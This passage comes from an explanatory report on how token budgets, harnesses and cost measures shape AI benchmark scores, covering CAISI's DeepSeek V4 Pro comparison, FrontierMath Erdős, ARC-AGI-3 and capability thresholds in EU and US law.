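If a quarter of attempts succeed, there are an average of three failures for each success. If a successful attempt costs $4 and a failed one costs $10, the expected cost per success is 4 + 3 × 10 = $34. Counting only the successful attempts would give $4. The difference is often large for language models, since Prucs and colleagues found that 97% of the models they tested used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones.

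UK AISI expects cost per success on a single task to be very high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then to fall, and then to rise again as extra tokens go into runs that will not succeed. Its results and Irregular's on difficult tasks follow this pattern. UK AISI suggests using the low point of this curve to choose a budget that captures capability without using more tokens than needed. This method can fail badly when an evaluator pools easy and hard tasks. In the earlier five-task benchmark, the model needs 300,000, 800,000, 4 million and 25 million tokens for four tasks and never solves the fifth.

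| Cap | Score | Tokens used on all five tasks | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 20% | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 million | 40% | 4.1 million | 2.1 million |
| 4 million | 60% | 13.1 million | 4.4 million |
| 25 million | 80% | 55.1 million | 13.8 million |
| 100 million | 80% | 130.1 million | 32.5 million |

The low point is at 300,000 tokens, where the model solves only the easiest task. An evaluator who stopped there would report 20% for a model that can reach 80%. One much harder problem can also dominate an average, so Hansen and colleagues average only over versions of the same problem.

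Cost per success is also unreliable when successes are rare. One success in 20 runs at $10 each gives a cost of $200 per success, but the 95% confidence interval on the success rate runs from about 0.13% to 25%, or about $40 to nearly $8,000 per success. The measure also assumes that someone can recognise a success. If a person has to check each attempt, the total should include the cost of checking.

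### Re-scoring from run logs

An evaluator who has kept detailed logs can often match budgets without running anything again. The logs need to show how many tokens the model had used at each submission and whether the submission was correct. To find the score at a smaller budget *b*, the evaluator counts a run as successful only if its first correct submission came within *b* tokens. McFadyen and colleagues write this as

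*S*(*b*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ *b*)

where *N* is the number of runs, *s*ᵢ is the final credit for run *i*, κᵢ is the number of tokens used when the run first earned it, and the last term is 1 if κᵢ is within the budget and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example, A scored 42% with one million tokens and B scored 50% with ten million, so either model could have been ahead at one million. Suppose each attempted 100 tasks, and B's logs show that 38 of its 50 successes came within one million tokens. B's score at one million is then 38%, and A leads by 4 points. Rescoring B from its logs removes the mismatch in budgets but doesn't reduce sampling error, and with only 100 tasks, that lead could still be luck.

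If the logs separate input, cached input and output tokens, the evaluator can also apply current prices to find which runs would have succeeded for $2. If the logs record times, the evaluator can instead apply a one-hour limit.

Re-scoring fails if B was told it had ten million tokens and planned accordingly, because it might have scored above 38% if told to finish within one million. Rerunning a random sample of tasks with an actual one-million-token cap would show how much this matters.

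Re-scoring can only lower a budget, so the evaluator can't use B's logs to tell how A would do with ten million tokens. To find out, the evaluator could continue A's stopped runs from where they ended. Restarting the failed tasks is easier to organise if nobody saved the agents' working environments, but it gives the model a second attempt at those tasks. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each task regardless of budget, it would solve about 50 of 100 at first and about 25 of the remaining 50 on a rerun. Its score would rise to about 75% even though the larger cap had no effect.

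### Combining runs with different caps

Sometimes a single model's runs have different token caps, perhaps because money ran short or several laboratories pooled their results. Counting every run stopped by its cap as a failure underestimates the score at the largest cap. Using only the runs with the largest cap wastes the data from the others.

Statisticians who study survival times after medical treatment have the same difficulty, because some patients are still alive when a study ends. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies their approach to agents. For each task, it records min(*T*, *C*), where *T* is the number of interactions needed for success and *C* is the point where observation stopped. It uses these records to predict upper bounds on how long agents will need.

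The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for such data, gives a capability curve directly. At each budget *t*ᵢ where a run succeeds, let *n*ᵢ be the number of runs still going just before that point and *d*ᵢ the number that succeed there. The estimated score at budget *b* is

*S*(*b*) = 1 − Π (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)

with the product taken over all successes up to *b*.

Suppose an evaluator runs model A 100 times, randomly assigning 50 runs a cap of one million tokens and the other 50 a cap of ten million. Within one million tokens, 24 runs in the first group and 18 in the second succeed, leaving 58% of all runs unsolved. The 32 unsolved runs in the second group continue, and 8 succeed by ten million tokens, leaving 24 unsolved. The estimated share of runs still unsolved at ten million tokens is 0.58 × 24/32 = 43.5%, which gives a score of 56.5%. Counting stopped runs as failures would give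 50%, and using only the second group would give 52%.

The method assumes that the runs stopped at one million tokens would have done about as well afterwards as the ones that continued. This is reasonable if the caps are random, but not if the evaluator gives small caps to easy tasks and large caps to hard ones. In that case, the runs that continue come from harder tasks, so the estimate is too low.

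The assumption also fails if a run stops because it is going badly. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, software ended a run when the agent kept submitting equivalent answers, and this accounted for most of the unsolved runs. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 succeed within one million tokens, 50 are stopped at that point for repetition, and 10 continue, of which 5 succeed. Treating the 50 stopped runs as ordinary censoring gives an estimated success rate of 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, although only 45% of the runs succeeded. The stopped runs should instead stay in the calculation as runs that never succeed, as should runs in which the agent gives up.

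The event being timed matters too. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) draws Kaplan–Meier curves for agents with a limit of 20 steps, but it times when an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode, so the curves show how long agents wait before making that claim and can't serve as capability curves. The paper also reports the area under the survival curve, which is the average number of steps before the claim, with runs that reach the limit counted as 20. If the event were success and the unit were tokens, that area would be the average number of tokens used per run, and dividing it by the success rate would give the number of tokens used per success.

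### Cutting one reasoning trace at several points

For single-answer questions, a researcher can plot score against token budget using one long response to each question. Wu and colleagues had five open-weight models generate a 16,000-token reasoning trace for each problem, prompting them to continue if they stopped early. They then cut each trace at budgets from 1,000 tokens upwards (prefix truncation) and made the model answer from what remained (budget forcing). Because each problem's trace is the same at every budget, differences between budgets don't come from variation between separate traces.

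Forcing an answer measures something different from an ordinary output cap. The Qwen model that reached its cap while writing "117" would probably have been right if forced to answer. Curves from forced answers therefore tend to be higher at small budgets than curves that count every unfinished response as wrong, so the two shouldn't appear on one graph as if they were the same.

Neither method shows how well a model uses a budget it can plan for. The first 2,000 tokens of a 16,000-token trace may contain only the early steps of a slow, thorough approach, whereas a model told to finish in 2,000 tokens might have chosen a quicker one. Prompting a model to continue after it would have stopped may lead it to abandon a correct answer.

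The method needs the full reasoning trace, which rules out most closed models. It also adds substantial computation. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, repeatedly asking for an answer during a trace added 43% to 83% to the operations needed for the original trace, even though each answer took at most 24 tokens and the reasoning so far was already in memory.

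Agents are harder to cut short in this way because they change files and other parts of their environment as they work. The evaluator would have to save the environment at each budget, then restore it and tell the agent to submit.

### Prompting strategies at equal budgets

In 2023, researchers were proposing elaborate prompting strategies that called a model many times per question, and often compared them with simpler methods that used far fewer calls. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gave the simpler methods a similar budget, in an early demonstration of why matching matters. Its main baseline was self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen.

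In one comparison, each method had up to about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency used 20 independent answers. Multi-agent debate used six copies of the model for three rounds, or 18 calls, with each copy reading the others' answers between rounds. Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again, used up to 19 calls. On samples of 100 questions from each of five datasets, self-consistency usually did better than the other two methods, except on HotpotQA, where it did about as well.

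In the first round of debate, six copies of the model answer independently, so debate and self-consistency are the same up to the sixth call. After that, debate improved much more slowly. The copies' answers became more alike with each round, and Wang and colleagues think this may have led the copies to settle on the same mistakes. Each round also used more tokens because there was more conversation to read, so debate looked worse when compute was measured in tokens than when it was measured in calls.

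Some strategies kept an advantage at equal budgets. On a number puzzle called Game of 24, Tree-of-Thoughts, which explores and prunes a branching set of partial solutions, clearly beat the alternatives with GPT-4 but trailed self-consistency by a wide margin with GPT-3.5. Reflexion also did much better than self-consistency when it was told which answers were correct, but not when GPT-4 had to judge them. A matched comparison therefore has to match the feedback as well as the tokens.

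The Game of 24 results also show that an average cost per success can hide how much the last few successes cost. When GPT-4 proposed steps and the cheaper GPT-3.5 judged them, Tree-of-Thoughts solved 72 of 100 puzzles for $33.53, or 47 cents each. With GPT-4 as the judge too, it solved 76 for $159.87, or $2.10 each, so the four additional solutions cost about $32 apiece.

These experiments used small samples of questions and models that are now old. McFadyen and colleagues later found that independent attempts help newer models less, which suggests that the simple baseline that did well in 2024 may be weaker for current agents. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because self-consistency has to choose one answer and pass@10 does not.

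### Extrapolating from cheap runs

Running every model at 50 or 100 million tokens is expensive, and UK AISI suggests that evaluators may need ways to estimate long-run performance from shorter runs. The obvious method is to fit a line to the score against the logarithm of the budget and extend it:

*S*(*b*) = α + β log₁₀ *b*

Suppose A's logs show that it had solved 33 of 100 tasks by 100,000 tokens and 42 by one million. If it gains another 9 points from the next tenfold increase, it will score 51% at ten million, one point ahead of B. That forecast has a margin of error of about 13 points from sampling alone, too wide to tell which model is ahead.

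The larger risk is choosing the wrong shape for the curve. UK AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Several curves pass through both points, and they disagree widely at 500 million:

| Assumed shape | Score at 500 million tokens |
|---|---|
| S-shaped curve that levels off at 35% | 35% |
| Straight line against the logarithm of tokens | 48% |
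| S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% | 66% |

The straight line also gives a negative score below about one million tokens and a score above 100% at large enough budgets, so it can only describe the middle of a curve. More points between 2 and 50 million tokens would help rule out some curve shapes, but a plateau that begins at 60 million would be hard to detect from runs that stop at 50 million.

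Extrapolation can also miss a later rise in scores. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who counted only completed attacks and stopped at 10 million would have recorded only zeros, and any curve fitted to those scores would have predicted zero at larger budgets too.

Two checks can catch the worst errors. One is the bound from unfinished runs, which would rule out the forecast of 51% if only 5% of A's runs had reached the cap. The other is to take models with long runs, hide their results above a small budget, fit the curve to the rest and compare its forecast with the hidden results. These errors give a realistic margin for forecasts of new models, provided that those models use extra tokens in much the same way. That may not hold, since newer models had steeper curves than older ones on several of UK AISI's benchmarks.

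Extending a sample of the runs is usually safer than forecasting the score at a larger budget. If all 58 of A's failures were runs stopped at one million tokens, the evaluator could continue a random 20 of them to ten million. That would take at most 180 million more tokens, instead of the 522 million needed for all 58. If 5 of the 20 succeeded, the estimate for A would be 42% + 58% × 5/20 = 56.5%. Continuing only 20 runs adds a margin of error of about 11 points, but the estimate doesn't depend on an assumption about the shape of the curve.

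## Published comparisons by official and independent evaluators

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI used the same token budgets and scaffold for every model, so unequal budgets can't have produced its result, but the comparison only measures the gap between the models at those budgets.

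### The benchmarks and their caps

CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields. The model ran as an agent with a token budget on only the first three in this table.

| Benchmark | Weighted-token budget | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 1 million | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 1 million | 78% | 60% | 44% |
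| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 500,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | – | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research-level science) | – | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | – | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | – | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

V4 Pro's hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used a statistical model to predict its results on the rest.

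CAISI set V4 Pro to maximum reasoning and used DeepSeek's recommended output cap. *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a digest of DeepSeek's technical report, shows the model's score on one mathematics benchmark rising from 9.2% without reasoning to 90.2% at maximum effort. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score, which makes a faulty installation unlikely.

CAISI's cap of one million weighted tokens allowed the agents to use far more tokens than the figure suggests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later CAISI report on another Chinese model, gives the weighting formula. Output counts in full, unique input counts at 23%, and all input, including text the model rereads, counts at 2%. The invented agent from earlier, which writes 1,000 tokens per turn and receives 1,000 back, would reach the cap in its 191st turn, after using about 36 million unweighted tokens. An agent that writes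 10,000 tokens per turn would reach it after about 16 million. The cap is therefore closer to UK AISI's budgets of 10 to 50 million tokens than to Epoch AI's one million for FrontierMath.

### How scores become months

CAISI combines the benchmarks with a method from item response theory, which psychologists developed to score students on exam questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

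*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI fitted a statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks in five fields, giving each field equal weight. It reported ability on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the statistical model predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

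CAISI converted points into months by plotting ability against release date and fitting a trend line to each country's frontier models. V4 Pro's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

That similarity is an average over very different results. CAISI's (2025) evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking includes GPT-5's scores on four of the same benchmarks, and V4 Pro beats GPT-5 on all four, with 74% against 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% against 87% on GPQA, and 97% and 96% against 92% on two mathematics contests. If the settings were the same, V4 Pro must have done worse than GPT-5 on other benchmarks for their overall results to be similar. These are most likely the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. Two of those three have the cap of one million weighted tokens, so the budget could considerably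 affect the eight-month estimate even though most of the benchmarks have no agent budget.

The choice of benchmarks also explains much of CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek. V4 Pro looks competitive on the tests in DeepSeek's report and weaker on tests that DeepSeek left out. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them use private tasks, which a developer can't easily train on.

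Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a forum thread in which commenters called the evaluation a "hit piece" and argued that private benchmarks are unfair to open-weight models, whose developers can't prepare for them. But American developers can't prepare for PortBench either. Other critics objected that the scaffold and token caps understated V4 Pro's capabilities. That may well be true, but the same caps may also have understated the American models' capabilities.

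### Whether the lag would survive a larger budget

The fitted statistical model has no term for the token budget, so θ is an AI model's ability at the cap CAISI chose. A larger cap would leave the lag at eight months if it raised every model's θ by the same amount, but would shrink the lag if V4 Pro gained more than the American models. V4 Pro would match Opus 4.6 only if its odds of success roughly tripled relative to Opus's.

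CAISI's cap probably stopped some runs that would have succeeded, because all ten models in UK AISI's study were still improving at 50 million tokens on similar hacking tasks. A higher cap could therefore change the measured lag, but it's harder to predict in which direction. Newer models in that study tended to gain more from extra tokens, and V4 Pro is newer than GPT-5, which would suggest a shorter lag. But the six models on the study's main benchmarks all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and V4 Pro may not use long runs as well as they do. Knowing what share of each model's runs reached the cap would help predict the direction, but CAISI's evaluation doesn't include it.

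CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified results tend to be lower than other evaluators', "likely due to system prompt, scaffolding, and token budget differences". It doesn't establish how much of the shortfall comes from each of these differences. CAISI's 74% for V4 Pro can be compared with its 81% for GPT-5.5, but not with a score that a developer obtained with its own settings.

UK AISI makes the same trade-off more openly. It says the 2.5-million-token cap used in its time horizon estimates "artificially lowers success rates" but keeps models comparable, and that without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons.

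The lag also depends on the field. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 perform like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall. CAISI's single estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro can't show whether the gap is growing, though The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites it as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground.

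One official comparison did use a much larger equal budget. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes gave agents up to 100 million tokens to attack The Last Ones, the simulated company network. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable models. The gap between Kimi K3 and the American frontier on this test is therefore still large at 100 million tokens. (For the invented agent, 100 million tokens at full weight are only about 2.5 million of CAISI's weighted tokens, so this budget is less than three times CAISI's, not a hundred times.)

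### V4 Pro's cost against GPT-5.4 mini

In a separate cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Its ability score was 749 ± 46, close enough to V4 Pro's 800 that the two may be equally capable. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks, and the difference across all seven ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

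These figures cover only tasks that both models solved. This avoids comparing an easy success with a hard one, but it excludes the cost of failed attempts, which customers also pay. CAISI also had to omit PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, two of the benchmarks where V4 Pro trails the leading American models most. The comparison therefore supports the claim that V4 Pro is often cheaper for work both models can do, at the prices their developers charged in spring 2026.

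Equal weighted-token budgets also cost different amounts. The invented agent's 190 turns would cost about $1.80 at DeepSeek's prices and about $3.80 at GPT-5.4 mini's, mainly because OpenAI charges more for cached input. If CAISI had matched spending instead, V4 Pro could have run for about 325 turns.

### Two of 68 Erdős problems, or five

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

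Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports attempts with Astra beyond the benchmark run, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run alone. Its official score remains 3%.

Only the two solutions found without extra attempts or larger budgets are comparable with the other models' zeros, because those models received neither. The three additional solutions each cost more than $300. Comparing all five with zero would combine the difference between models with an elevenfold difference in spending. The zeros are also censored results, because every failed attempt by every model ran out of budget.

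Two successes against none is weak evidence on its own, because McNemar's test can't give a p-value below 0.5 when only two problems separate a pair of models. But Astra solved the same two conjectures in all eight of its further attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models made eight attempts at them in total, and all failed. Astra's setups varied, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

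The benchmark run also needed a correction. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that stopped at a nominal $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of each attempt from its token counts and removed one solution, a disproof that had cost $405.

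This comparison uses the re-scoring from logs described earlier and has the same weakness. Astra could check its remaining budget with a tool, but the tool showed about $160 when Astra had really spent $300. Astra may have worked more slowly than it would have if it had seen the true figure. The two solutions that count cost $218 and $247, so modest changes in pace could have affected the result, though the repeated successes make this less of a concern.

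The larger effort cost much more per success. The benchmark run cost about $10,000 per solved conjecture, while the further attempts cost about $67,000 for each of the three additional conjectures they solved. Some of that money went into solving the first two again, so a search aimed only at new solutions would have been cheaper.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists these outside solutions separately and doesn't count them towards any model's score. This is sensible because the first model to solve a problem may only be the first that someone tried hard enough. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an earlier case in which two users got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem. Three other models could also solve it at least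 some of the time when Epoch AI ran them in its own scaffold.

### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra also has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal. The scores differ because of the scaffold, which the benchmark's organisers call a harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table gives Astra's score and the cost of the run at each effort setting.

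| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Every run with the adapter scored higher and cost less than every run without it. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Giving both harnesses the same number of tokens would therefore not remove the difference, and might widen it. Standard runs mostly became cheaper at higher effort, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

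OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

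Many reports nevertheless compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did this. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, which is still about eight times as high as Sol's. Sol's 38.3% isn't comparable with Astra's 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games and Astra's score comes from a semi-private set.

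ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fairer. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its products, because it trained its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument has merit because an identical interface can handicap one model more than another. Comparing models as people use them would require an adapter for each provider, and the scores would then measure the model and its software together.

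Rival models might gain as much from a different harness. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 using its own agent harness, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Although this is a vendor's claim about its own product, it is a good reason not to treat the difference between Astra's 99.9% and Opus 5's 30.16% as the gap between the two models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with its harness.

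### The budgets developers state

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% and a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on the same benchmark, with a limit of 300 messages per task. Readers would need to know that OpenAI used the same limit and scoring method before treating the difference as progress between the two models.

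Model developers sometimes state part of the budget. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes that Astra's 99.2% on a reverse-engineering test counts success "within four attempts". The score is therefore not directly comparable with another model's single-attempt score, and the number of attempts does not determine how many tokens each one used.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, claimed that the model's coding capability falls between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 "under similar token consumption". That qualification is useful, but similar consumption does not imply an equal cap. Two models can use the same average number of tokens while one of them stops early on easy tasks and runs out of tokens on hard ones. On PortBench, with equal caps, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 41.7%, compared with the 60% it had measured for the older Opus 4.6.

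OpenAI said the tokens needed to find ten new mathematical results would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices, according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. At Astra's own prices, they would cost nearly twice as much, or about $400 per result. That figure can't be compared with Epoch AI's $10,000 per solved conjecture, because the problems differ and Epoch AI's figure includes the 66 failed attempts, while OpenAI's may exclude spending on problems Astra didn't solve.

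## Using reported scores to set legal obligations

In the EU, California, New York and Illinois, most legal duties on developers of advanced AI models depend on how much computation was used to train the model, and those in the American states also depend on the developer's revenue. None of the duties is yet triggered by a specific benchmark score. Scores matter mainly in the EU, where the European Commission can use them to classify a model and a developer can use them to avoid some tests.

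### Where scores count in current law

The EU AI Act puts extra duties, including risk assessment, on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026, lists two ways a model can enter that category. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable methods "including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities.

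Annex XIII lists benchmarks and evaluations alongside model size, training data and number of users. For models that power agents, the AI Act Service Desk says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. A developer whose model passes the training threshold may also argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and could naturally cite low scores as evidence. But neither Article 51 nor the annex specifies a benchmark, a pass mark or a token budget. The Commission can add benchmarks through further legislation. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) examines the subject for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

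The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" models. If evaluators recorded the leading models' scores with 50 million tokens per task and then test a new model with one million, the new model could score lower despite being just as capable.

Developers can show that they meet the systemic-risk duties by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which includes adapting inference compute, scaffolds and tools. Developers must at least match what the relevant misusers could realistically achieve. The Code doesn't specify how many tokens or dollars this takes.

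Under the Code, a comparison of two models' scores can also change what a developer must do. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other conditions, its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are at most negligibly higher. Its developer may then skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise requires. A related rule exempts a model from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. Under both rules, the developer benefits if its own model scores low and the other model scores high.

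California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and uses revenue to identify large developers. New York and Illinois mainly use the same kinds of thresholds. All three states rely on safety frameworks that the developers write themselves, so the companies largely decide which capabilities count as dangerous and how to test for them.

These frameworks are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the totals ranged from 8% to 34%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but if the framework doesn't specify a token budget,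 the state has little basis for objecting to a small one.

US federal policy adds no binding rule. In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary document promising to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with outside evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that those evaluators have no uniform rules to follow.

### How far inference can replace training

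A training-compute threshold works well only while training compute predicts what models can do. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that extra inference can make up for less training. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations gets 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷. It would stay below the EU and Californian thresholds, although 10²⁷ is well above both.

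Ord wants regulators to keep training thresholds, because heavily trained models also gain from extra inference, and current methods of using more inference often hit a plateau. He considers adding a second, lower threshold for models post-trained to use large inference budgets, though this would make the line less clear. He also considers a threshold based on capability tests with significant inference budgets, which he says EU law would allow but SB 53 would not.

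Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, objects to a threshold that simply adds inference compute to training compute, because it would depend on how people use a model when the aim is to regulate the model itself. A capability test at a stated token budget mostly avoids this problem, since the model's classification doesn't change with how much inference compute each customer uses.

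The size of the effect matters to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose Technical Governance Team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026), a fellow on the team's programme writing in a personal capacity, examined whether inference would undermine such limits. He grouped published scores by estimated training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best in each group. He estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude).

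That estimate comes from a single comparison. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models with about a tenth of the training compute used 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude more, which doesn't quite match the stated rate. Both the stated rate and this increase are within the range of one to two orders that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated earlier. The counts appear to be totals for the whole benchmark, which would mean about 8,000 and 560 tokens per question. These are budgets for single answers, so they are weak evidence about agents that use millions of tokens on one task.

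Measuring the exchange in tokens also overstates the extra computation it requires. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller, so it uses fewer operations per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, a common rule for efficient training, the smaller model has about a third of the parameters. Using 25 times as many tokens would then take about eight times as many operations.

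Ruiloba Portilla thinks his results slightly weaken Ord's example, but his exchange rate supports it. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute are worth one of training compute, Ord's extra four orders of inference are worth 2.9 of training, which would raise a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to the equivalent of about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The case against the example therefore depends on the finding that scores stop rising before a model can use that much inference.

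This finding is less secure than it looks because the curves join the best scores at each level of token use, and those scores come from different models. A model that used more tokens and scored lower may just be wordy, so the curves can level off even if no individual model has plateaued. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, relies on estimates of training compute for most closed models, and covers mainly science questions and other tasks with checkable answers.

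Two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model took nine times as much training compute. It gained about five times as much as the smaller one from extra tokens on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but less than the smaller one on tau2-bench, a test of tool use. On SciCode, the smaller model gains so little from each extra token that it can't easily catch up by using more of them, which is evidence against Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that inference replaces training best on harder tasks.

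A training threshold still works fairly well for picking out the leading models, because models with more training scored higher at any given level of token use. Regulators who want to keep all unregulated models below a fixed level of danger also need to allow for inference. Suppose models trained with 10²⁵ operations become dangerous at ordinary token budgets, and attackers can use 1,000 times as much inference. At a rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference to one of training, the threshold would have to fall by 2.1 orders of magnitude, to about 7 × 10²². It would then cover many models that are harmless even with a large token budget, and only capability tests could distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

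### Is the model above a threshold?

The simplest rule would impose duties when a model reaches a set score, such as 60% on a suite of hacking tasks. If the evaluator allows too few tokens, a model can score below 60% when it would reach that mark at a realistic budget. The developer then benefits by avoiding the duties, and anyone the model later harms loses out. Since a score obtained under a token cap is only a lower bound, a score above 60% establishes that the duties apply, but a score below 60% may not rule them out.

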